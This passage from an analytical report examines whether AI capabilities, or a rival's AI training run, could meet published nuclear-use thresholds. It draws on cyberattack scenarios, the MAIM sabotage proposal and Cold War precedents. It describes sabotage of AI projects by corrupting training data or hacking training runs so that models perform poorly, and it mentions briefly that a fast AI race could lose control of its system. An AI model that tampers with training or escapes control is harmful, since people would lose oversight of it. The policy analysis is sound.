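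Companies and governments assess how well AI models can hack. OpenAI's safety framework includes "High" and "Critical" levels of cyber capability, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs its own tests. A high rating or test score would be a reason for concern about many networks, but it would not show that a model could disable an isolated nuclear command network. An attacker would struggle to build a realistic simulation of such a network for testing malware, since the network's design is secret. Winter-Levy points out that testing the malware on the real network could look like the start of a first strike.

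Acton warns, however, that physically isolating a network does not fully protect it. An isolated network still needs parts from outside, which an attacker might tamper with before they arrive.

Better software skills do not solve the separate problem of access. According to Schneider, an attacker would have to tap fibre-optic cables on the victim's territory or intercept encrypted radio and satellite links from within line of sight. She considers command centres the hardest cyber targets and also the most dangerous, because a state that gained access might be tempted to strike first. Tampering with components inside the weapons would take years of planning.

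Even a successful attack would probably disable command only temporarily. Acton calls a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because a state with enough time could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to send its orders. He expects a "pause button" at best. But a pause could give a rival that can already destroy nearly all of the state's nuclear forces more time to find and destroy the remaining launchers.

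Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their country's nuclear command is to cyberattack. Acton cites three, including a former general in the missile forces, who wrote that the systems are isolated and in all probability not vulnerable. Another prominent scholar, Sergey Rogov, said cyber weapons could paralyse the entire system. Both views predate recent advances in AI, which help defenders as well as attackers. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cyber defence of its own nuclear command.

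An attacker might also act on an ability it does not have. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used war games to study cyber threats to nuclear command. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, they concluded that the greater danger comes from attackers who trust their hacking tools too much and therefore attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

### Finding the leaders

Belmark could instead use AI to locate the people who give the orders. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts on land and target airborne ones more precisely. But an attacker may know exactly where a deep bunker is and still be unable to destroy it. Lalwani mentions some about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

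Some states already plan for attacks on leaders. South Korea's "Kill Chain" strategy provides for pre-emptive strikes on North Korea's missiles, and possibly its leadership, if the North appears about to attack. Kim cited Kill Chain by name when he presented the 2022 nuclear law, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has recently used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, but this does not show that AI can continuously track a well-protected leader.

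Unlike dormant code, a satellite that follows a motorcade leaves nothing behind in the command system, so this kind of surveillance does not meet the Russian or American thresholds unless someone attacks. Even then, 19(c) might not apply, because it protects state and military facilities and does not mention people. It would cover a strike on a command post with the president inside, but might not cover the killing of a president who was on holiday.

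North Korea's nuclear law explicitly protects the leadership. Tracking Kim would meet the law's threshold only if he judged that an attack on him was near. South Korea's announced plans to target the North's leadership make that judgement easier to reach in a crisis, and an AI system that could always locate him would make it easier still.

### Retaliation without the leader

A state that fears decapitation can arrange for others to retaliate if its leader dies or loses contact with the nuclear forces. This weakens the "use it or lose it" argument, because Belmark would gain much less by killing Arden's president. Arden also wouldn't have to justify using nuclear weapons against a capability alone, since nobody would fire until Belmark had attacked.

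States have prepared in several ways to retaliate if their leaders are killed. Britain has its letters of last resort. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the national command, according to Winter-Levy. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Business Standard, expects North Korea to rely on people "for the moment". For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in a conflict and then authorise the launch.

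Delegation carries serious risks. A commander might mistake a local communications failure for an attack, or fire when the orders do not allow it. Suppose Arden gives authority to twelve commanders, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance a year of using it wrongly. The chance that at least one does so is about 1.2 percent a year and 11 percent over a decade. Acton argues that cyber threats increase the risks of delegation because the officers who can launch without electronic communications tend to be junior and numerous. States may also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that hackers could use them to block an authorised launch.

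Arden could reduce the risk by letting commanders fire only if they had lost contact with the capital and sensors had also detected nuclear explosions there. This would work well against accidents, which seldom produce both signs at once, but less well against an intruder who could cut the link and falsify the sensor data. A fully automatic system would be more vulnerable to that deception because no officer could check whether the signals made sense. It would also fit badly with the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that China and the United States publicly affirmed in November 2024.

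Delegated retaliation can also conflict with declared policy. If Belmark killed China's leaders with conventional missiles, or cut them off by cyberattack, a nuclear response would break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, whoever gave the order. Under North Korean law, by contrast, delegation can keep a nuclear threshold from being met. The "catastrophic crisis" clause applies only when there is no alternative to nuclear weapons. As long as Kim can protect his deterrent by naming someone to retaliate after his death, a rival's unused ability to kill him does not meet that condition.

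## A rival's AI project before it yields a weapon

Belmark's AI project could alarm Arden long before it produced anything able to find a submarine or enter a command network. Suppose Belmark owns several very large data centres, which hold the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. One of them is four months into a *training run*, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Belmark's researchers expect this model to take over much of their work, so that each generation of AI helps to build the next. They call the programme scientific and commercial, and no military system depends on it yet. Arden's advisers fear that it will eventually let Belmark dictate to everyone, although they cannot say what weapon Belmark would use.

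With the tracking network and the dormant code, Arden knew which capability it feared. With an AI project that has not yet yielded a weapon, it has to predict both what the project will invent and how that would affect its nuclear force. A clause that covers a finished disarming option may therefore not cover the research that might lead to one.

### Dominance with and without a nuclear monopoly

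*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a state might gain from AI. The lower, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still worked. It could come from next-generation drones, or from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. The higher, a "strategic monopoly", would overturn the nuclear balance and leave the fate of rivals "subject to its will". The paper's examples include the ability to detect submarines wherever they hide, locate every mobile launcher, or stop any retaliation with missile defence.

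A nuclear power facing subnuclear dominance might lose a conventional war or much of its trade, but it could still threaten nuclear retaliation if the dominant state demanded a change of government. Its survival would be much less in doubt than under a monopoly, so a clause about survival fits subnuclear dominance less well. The difference matters less for a clause about vital interests, because a state can lose some of those while keeping its nuclear weapons.

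A government cannot tell from a rival's training run how much military dominance the project will produce. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so the same project could produce a monopoly, a lesser dominance, or neither. A government that invoked a survival clause during the run would have to assume that the project would lead to a monopoly.

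### The sabotage proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, and they hope the prospect will discourage such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The rival would start with espionage. It might then turn to covert sabotage, for example by bribing or blackmailing an insider to tamper with the training data, or by hacking the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by physical attacks on the building, though they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The last step is "broader hostilities", including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

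MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but its penalty for racing ahead is non-nuclear: the AI project is disabled. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the arrangement would exist alongside nuclear deterrence without displacing it. The last step is less clearly non-nuclear, because they describe it partly as climbing "existing escalation ladders", which between nuclear powers eventually lead to nuclear war. However, they do not propose using nuclear weapons against an AI project.

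Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) closely resembles a threat condition, except that the response is sabotage rather than nuclear use. A state may act once it believes a rival's AI project endangers its survival, even if no one has attacked it. The proposal shows that serious people find this reasoning persuasive for a limited response, but this is weak support for applying it to nuclear weapons.

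### From a training run to lost sovereignty

An adviser who wanted Arden's president to treat the project as grounds for nuclear use would have to argue as follows.

1. Belmark's project will succeed.
2. Success will overcome nuclear deterrence.
3. Belmark will use its advantage to subordinate other states.
4. Subordination is a loss of sovereignty.
5. Arden's declared threshold covers that loss without requiring an attack.
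6. Nuclear use would prevent it.

The first three claims are forecasts. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 51 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, the combined chance falls to 22 percent.

Forecasts of success usually cover the whole field over decades, while Arden needs to know about one project in the next year or two. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much earlier. The argument that a breakthrough could come suddenly depends on AI doing AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human pace. They point out that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

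They also think that a state which attempted this at full speed would probably lose control of the result. Belmark could not then use the system to subordinate anyone, so the third claim would fail, but Arden would be no safer. The adviser can therefore also argue that, whatever Belmark intends, an AI that nobody controls endangers every state's survival, including Belmark's. This argument could fit North Korea's "catastrophic crisis" clause, which names no cause, more easily than the Russian or French conditions.

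Whether a successful AI project would overcome nuclear deterrence is as doubtful as it was for the tracking network, and there is no system yet to examine. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes it would, to show that anyone who would race for superintelligence because it promises a decisive military advantage should expect rivals to fight over it for the same reason. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubts that an early superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he thinks an attempt to disable a large arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

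Evidence about Belmark's intentions would be indirect. Most of these writers have in mind a real case, in which China fears an American project. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. Chinese officials could also quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman cite these phrases as giving China and Russia clear reason to worry. Amodei does not make American foreign policy, but a worried government may not give that fact much weight.

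Delaney distinguishes being able to prevail over a rival from being able to do so with negligible harm to oneself. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might lose trade by coercing China, divert resources from its own growth, and put some American cities at risk if any Chinese warheads survived. He suggests that Washington could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts it would accept such a strict constraint, and without something similar its promises would face the usual commitment problem.

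A subordinated state has not necessarily lost its sovereignty. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power or if the country is no longer a great power. The second outcome would be a historic defeat, but many sovereign states are not great powers. A state that had to buy all its advanced AI from a rival would depend on that rival but could keep its government, territory and laws. The fourth claim holds only if Belmark goes on to control Arden's political decisions.

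Few published thresholds satisfy the fifth claim. The American main clause and North Korea's fifth case do not mention an attack, but they do not mention sovereignty either. Russia's policy mentions sovereignty, but only to limit which conventional aggression can meet its threshold.

The claim that nuclear use would prevent the outcome is the least convincing. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy enough infrastructure to erase the leader's advantage without starting an all-out war. Delaney mentions that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and delay AI development by years. Either kind of nuclear attack might work for a time, but the target would be a nuclear power that could still retaliate from submarines at sea. Belmark could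 also have stored copies of its models elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they built them.

Arden would not need nuclear weapons to hit a data centre either. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that moving it underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. If a conventional missile or a hacker can stop the project, the president can hardly say that only nuclear weapons would do, as North Korea's clause requires.

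### What an outsider can observe

Arden would also have to decide when the danger had become real. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman compares this with the detection of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion, but some senior American officials still would not believe their monopoly had ended. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know for certain when a rival's AI has begun to improve itself, and people may take a long time to agree that it has.

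A large project is nevertheless hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman say a foreign intelligence service could watch its electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' movements. Arden would learn from these signs that Belmark has an enormous data centre, but much less about what the model inside it can do. Delaney thinks China's spies could probably follow technical progress in American laboratories. But influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate reports.

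The speed of progress affects both whether a rival has reason to act on such reports and whether it can act in time. Gradual progress gives the rival time to notice, but it may also let the rival catch up or steal the model, and then no decisive advantage appears. If progress is sudden, the advantage may be real, but the rival could learn of it too late. Delaney expects the most dangerous case to be between these two, a takeoff lasting months to years, and thinks China would probably notice it in time.

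The rate of progress matters more than the current lead. Suppose Belmark is six months ahead of Arden. If both countries work at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. If AI doubles Belmark's speed while Arden's stays the same, the gap grows to a year after another six months. If AI makes Belmark ten times faster, the gap grows to five years over the same period. Arden could know today's lead exactly and still not know which of these cases it faced.

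Published evidence does not settle the question either. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such an acceleration are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. But they call AI's future course highly uncertain and note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

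An AI could do much of a laboratory's work without speeding up its research much, if progress depended on scarce chips or slow experiments. Even Belmark's own managers might not know in advance whether their research would speed up twofold or tenfold. If Arden had to rely on such evidence, it could find support for either alarm or patience.

The lack of a clear event also makes it hard to apply a declared threshold. Delaney notes that a project has no definite point at which it becomes intolerable, so the leading state could add computing power in small steps and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. He adds that vague red lines can still deter, as NATO's do when Russian aircraft approach its airspace. But a vague red line does not help a president decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

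### Would a rival attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, is RAND's most direct study of the question. It lists the factors that push states towards preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks). The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios. It rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms, but finds that a state is more likely to attack preventively to preserve its own monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

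On RAND's account, the state that leads in AI is the likelier attacker. If Belmark already had advanced AI and struck Arden to keep it from catching up, it could hardly claim that its own survival was in danger. French policy explicitly excludes using nuclear weapons to consolidate a military advantage. The threat conditions in nuclear doctrine therefore cover an attack by the leader less well than one by the state that is behind.

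Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would go to war over AI, partly because officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They consider nuclear risk-taking especially likely if a rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves at an explosive rate. If disbelief is what prevents war, better evidence could remove that protection. The newsletter Import AI raises a similar concern about the RAND report, since teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could also make them readier to attack. Rendall and his co-authors add that AI competition would worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A war that began there could meet several of the attack conditions for nuclear use, regardless of how states classify a training run.

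They support their doubts about war by citing a 2025 post by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney's own later paper weighs the arguments on both sides and gives rough probabilities. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage restrains the United States.

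The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. Delaney doesn't equate this with nuclear war. The possible Chinese actions he lists range from cyberattacks through assassinations and missile strikes to tactical nuclear weapons and high-altitude nuclear explosions, and he thinks the more drastic ones are much less likely. His numbers are therefore compatible with RAND's low estimate for war, but they suggest that the risk comes mainly from how the victim of sabotage would respond.

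Other specialists object to building policy on sabotage at all. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM "compelling" but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of "threats of preventive war". That description is fair, because the saboteur acts to stop an expected shift in power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition, whoever leads it, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons as they appear. For Arden, similar advice would mean dispersing submarines and launchers while Belmark's training run continues.

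Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify a practical weakness in mutual sabotage, which requires laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists but insecure enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of war as high whether states rely on sabotage or the United States races for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, also conclude that both paths raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say they cannot determine which raises it more.

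### When the saboteur supplies the attack

Belmark's training run does not meet an attack condition, but Arden's sabotage of it might. If Arden bombs the data centre because it fears for its sovereignty, only Belmark has suffered an armed attack, which puts Belmark in the better legal position. Belmark can then claim self-defence under the UN Charter and look in its own nuclear doctrine for a clause that covers the bombing.

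Whether interference with the project counts as an attack depends on the method. Under Acton's definition, espionage alone is not an attack, because it leaves the system working. Covert sabotage is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover, and Belmark may never learn why its model performed poorly. The same uncertainty could lead it to blame Arden for an ordinary fault. A cyberattack that openly shut down the cooling system would be an attack in the normal sense, though rarely a grave one. A missile strike would clearly be an attack.

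The following table applies each doctrine to two situations. In the first column of verdicts, the state holding the doctrine is in Arden's position and fears a rival's project. In the other two columns, it is in Belmark's position, and its own project has been sabotaged by another state.

| Doctrine | A rival's project alone | Its own project hacked | Its own data centres bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
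| Russia | Does not fit | Does not fit, unless the hack affects facilities essential to a nuclear response | Fits, if the attacker uses ballistic missiles or a massed air attack |
| China | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| India | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| France | Does not fit | Fits only if stretched | Fits, if the president counts the project as a vital interest |
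| Britain | Does not fit | Fits only if stretched | Fits, if the circumstances are extreme |
| United States | Fits only if stretched | Fits only if stretched | Fits, if the attack is "significant" |
| North Korea | Fits only if stretched | Fits only if stretched | Fits, if Kim counts them as important strategic objects |

No doctrine plainly covers an AI project that has not yet produced a weapon. North Korea's clause can cover a completed capability that could disarm the country and leave Kim no other protection, but a training run leaves him time and other means, and a nuclear strike might not stop it. An American president would have to treat a forecast as a present danger to vital interests, even though the 2018 review calls for changes to forces, policy and posture in response to a possible breakthrough. Britain's self-defence ground does not apply either, because a prime minister would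 have to treat research as a weapon and that weapon as an imminent attack. The four situations for nuclear use that Pakistan described in 2002 all require India to have already done something.

A raid on one data centre would hardly threaten Russia's sovereignty, but only condition 19(d) requires such a threat. Condition 19(a) covers ballistic missiles launched at Russian territory and does not require them to carry nuclear warheads or aim at anything important. Condition 19(e) covers a massed air attack once it has crossed the border, whatever its target. A conventional missile strike on a Russian laboratory might therefore meet a declared nuclear threshold at the moment of launch, even if its planner thought of it as a limited act.

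The 2018 US review includes attacks on infrastructure among its examples, and a large data centre is infrastructure in the ordinary sense. The 2022 text requires a strategic effect, and a president could plausibly decide that destroying a national AI programme had one. But Rehman points out that no US declaratory policy puts particular AI companies off limits or places their computing facilities under US nuclear protection in wartime. He considers this gap dangerous because an adversary might see a private laboratory as a softer target than a military base. He warns that even hacking such a laboratory in peacetime could look like a serious provocation.

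Some measures that supporters recommend would make sabotage less likely to meet these thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage should also want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can hack a project has less reason to bomb it. A strike that killed few people and spared the power grid would be harder to call an extreme circumstance. However, much of this benefit would be lost if the data centre also served the armed forces, since the victim might believe the real target was its military command.

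The danger may grow with each retaliation. Suppose Arden corrupts Belmark's training run, and Belmark traces the intrusion and destroys the building that houses Arden's hackers. Arden has suffered an armed attack, so its conditions for nuclear use in response to an attack may be met. If it then fires missiles at Belmark's data centres, Belmark can invoke its own conditions too. Neither government's policy permitted nuclear use over the AI project, but within a few days both could plausibly claim that the other had met a declared threshold.

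## How states have acted on breakthroughs and on their own stated conditions

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each considered or threatened force when rivals pursued capabilities they feared. American officers drafted nuclear options, but neither government used nuclear weapons to stop a rival's breakthrough. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine struck parts of Russia's nuclear system, arguably meeting a condition that Moscow had published, and Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons.

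### The American monopoly and its end

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could threaten it. The following year, a board that had studied the Bikini atomic tests for the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Washington to revise its traditional idea of aggression so that the president could order an atomic strike to forestall an atomic attack. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal.

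The question became more urgent once Moscow had the bomb. In April 1950 officials from the State and Defense Departments completed *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy. They feared that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack that the United States, without much stronger forces, could not be reasonably sure of surviving. They set out four courses: continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. War would have meant using nuclear weapons at once, because the United States could otherwise do little more than fight delaying actions in the early stages.

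The drafters rejected war largely because they did not think it would work. They expected the Soviet government to survive an atomic attack and its armies to overrun much of Europe and Asia. A military committee had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The drafters also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Fear of nuclear retaliation can hardly have been the main reason, because in 1950 Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. The drafters chose the build-up instead, but they did not rule out pre-emption. They wanted American forces ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack landed.

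The Truman administration disavowed or punished officials who publicly advocated preventive war. When Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, called in August 1950 for a war to compel peace, the administration disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. President Eisenhower still raised the idea privately in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. He wrote to his secretary of state that duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

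Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being policy. The Office of Net Assessment report holds that it was never seriously considered, and that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason. Marc Trachtenberg, who called the shrinking American lead a "wasting asset" in the title of an article, argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have thought, according to a roundtable on his work by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians. Eisenhower's letter supports Trachtenberg on the strength of the impulse. The military argument in *NSC 68* suggests that military reasons also mattered a good deal in why nothing came of it.

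### China's first bomb

The American response to China's nuclear programme is better documented. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed it from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy believed a nuclear China would endanger the American position in Asia. One adviser recalled that Kennedy saw a Chinese test as likely to be the worst event of the 1960s.

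In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs reported on ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban. Their list ranged from propaganda, sabotage, blockade and conventional air strikes on nuclear plants to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic". That summer the Pentagon asked for a plan for a conventional attack on the plants, which the Chiefs finished in mid-December. The large number of sorties it required probably encouraged them to suggest studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. Burr and Richelson think the Chiefs' superiors "undoubtedly" disregarded the suggestion. The CIA also examined a plan to drop Taiwanese commandos near the plants.

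Kennedy most wanted a Soviet partner against China's nuclear program. To get one, he was prepared to consider giving up a proposed NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained". The Soviet ambassador turned down similar approaches in May 1963 and September 1964.

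Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter "the real relations of power" among the major states, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he analyzed the military options and warned that American intelligence might not have found all the targets. Even a successful attack would probably delay China by only four or five years, after which it would have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. He was facing an election on a peace platform and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War.

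China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. American analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, probably from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. Fallout from the test showed that it used enriched uranium instead. The uranium came from Lanzhou, a plant the analysts had described as behind schedule, so a raid on Baotou alone would have missed the bomb's source of fuel.

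China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, which made it a far easier target than a nuclear-armed rival would be. Even so, the case for striking did not hold up under analysis, and nobody consulted a published nuclear threshold in the process. The motive returned in 1965, when US Navy officials, who feared that China would soon have missile-launching submarines, proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

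### Soviet hints in 1969

Khrushchev's successors came to fear the Chinese arsenal much more than he had admitted. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and another serious clash followed in August on the Xinjiang border. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with close links to the KGB, raised the possibility of an attack in a London newspaper.

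Whether Soviet leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons is much less certain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had favoured a massive nuclear attack on China, but this is one man's recollection of a debate inside a closed government. Burr and Richelson write that Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear capability but leave open whether it meant to carry out the threat.

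The hints may have been intended to get Beijing to negotiate. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. Washington had also made clear that it did not want China crushed. A strike would have risked a long war against a country of about 800 million people, and China might have kept a few warheads to respond with. The case is a poor match for a breakthrough without an attack, because Chinese troops had already killed Soviet soldiers.

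### The Soviet response to Star Wars

The closest Cold War parallel to Belmark's interceptors is President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, a research programme on missile defences that included weapons in space. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig traces the Soviet response through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department.

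Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to deny them the ability to retaliate after a first strike. They feared that American defences could stop whatever Soviet forces remained after an American first strike, even though they did not expect the defences to stop a full Soviet attack. This fear, which closely resembles the modern fear of a disarming option, came at a time when new American missiles were becoming better at destroying Soviet ones and others were about to arrive in Europe.

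The options Podvig reconstructs were diplomatic and technical. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and announced that it would stop testing its own anti-satellite weapons. It later insisted that neither side could cut its missiles without limits on defences. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986 it offered deep cuts, then withdrew them when Reagan refused to restrict his programme. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership had also approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defence and the other on space weapons, to create a technical base by 1995 in case the country needed to deploy its own defence. Many of the projects were older ones that designers in the defence industry, seeing an opportunity, had repackaged.

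The Soviet Union did not need a desperate response because it had time and cheaper countermeasures. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser and other directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig (2013) adds that the American programme led Moscow to start several projects for missiles that could get past such a defence, rather than persuading it that missiles were futile. A nuclear attack would have brought full American retaliation, and Soviet scientists did not expect even prototypes for fifteen years. In 1987 Moscow dropped its objections and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

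### Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that a government will risk nuclear war over a capability that nobody has used. In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, from which nuclear warheads could reach much of the United States within minutes. The Soviet Union had not attacked, and Cuba had consented to the missiles.

Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion. The Joint Chiefs favoured air strikes. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", while American bombers went on a higher alert than at any other time in the Cold War. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had thought the chance of war was between one in three and even. The danger was greater than he knew, because Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons.

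Kennedy's explicit nuclear threat during the Cuban missile crisis was conditional on an attack. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, requiring full retaliation. He treated the Soviet missile deployment itself as grounds for a blockade, and perhaps later for conventional strikes. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

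The crisis supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that a great power might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance. It gives much weaker support to the idea that such a power would start a nuclear war deliberately. It also shows how the risk could arise, since a blockade or a conventional strike might have led to fighting that met a state's declared condition for using nuclear weapons in response to an attack.

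In 1962, the Soviet Union's position was closer to Arden's than America's was. It had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and American planners had studied a disarming first strike the year before. Khrushchev responded partly by moving shorter-range missiles to Cuba. This was reckless, but he was trying to restore his deterrent rather than use it before he lost it.

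### Few cases and missing records

These cases make preventive nuclear use look unlikely, but none involved the strongest motive for it. No leader had good evidence that a rival was about to gain a reliable way to disarm their country and that no countermeasure would be ready in time. China was still building its first bomb in 1964, and the American missile shield never worked as Reagan had hoped.

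The surviving records are also uneven. When Burr and Richelson wrote, details of the joint American and Taiwanese planning group on China's nuclear sites were unavailable, and most of Robert Johnson's study of military action was still secret. The Soviet evidence for 1969 is even thinner, and Podvig relies heavily on one official's collection. Some people may therefore have supported a nuclear option that does not appear in these papers.

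It is also impossible to isolate why the weapons stayed unused. In 1964 an election, the war in Vietnam, poor intelligence and Soviet refusal all favoured restraint, so the outcome might have been the same without any one of them. Gavin (2019) describes this difficulty in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, in a section headed "Writing the History That Never Happened", and notes that good historians offer context and uncertainty where policymakers want lessons. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues more broadly that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain important American choices about nuclear weapons over eight decades.

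### Ukrainian strikes on radars and bombers

Russia's war in Ukraine is a case in which an adversary did act against a nuclear force. In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and flew towards another near Orsk, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. Both radars warn Moscow of incoming ballistic missiles. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine released more than a hundred small drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and hit long-range bombers at several air bases, including one in the Arctic and one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about half of those.

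A different edition of Russia's policy was in force on each date. Both editions included the condition on facilities essential to a nuclear response, but *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Taranov, 2024) lists the condition on massed air attacks as new in 2024.

| Russian condition | Radars, May 2024 (2020 text) | Bombers, June 2025 (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
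| Action affecting facilities essential to a nuclear response | Fits on a literal reading, if the radar is essential | Fits only if stretched |
| Conventional aggression | Does not fit, because the state's existence was not in danger | Fits only if stretched |
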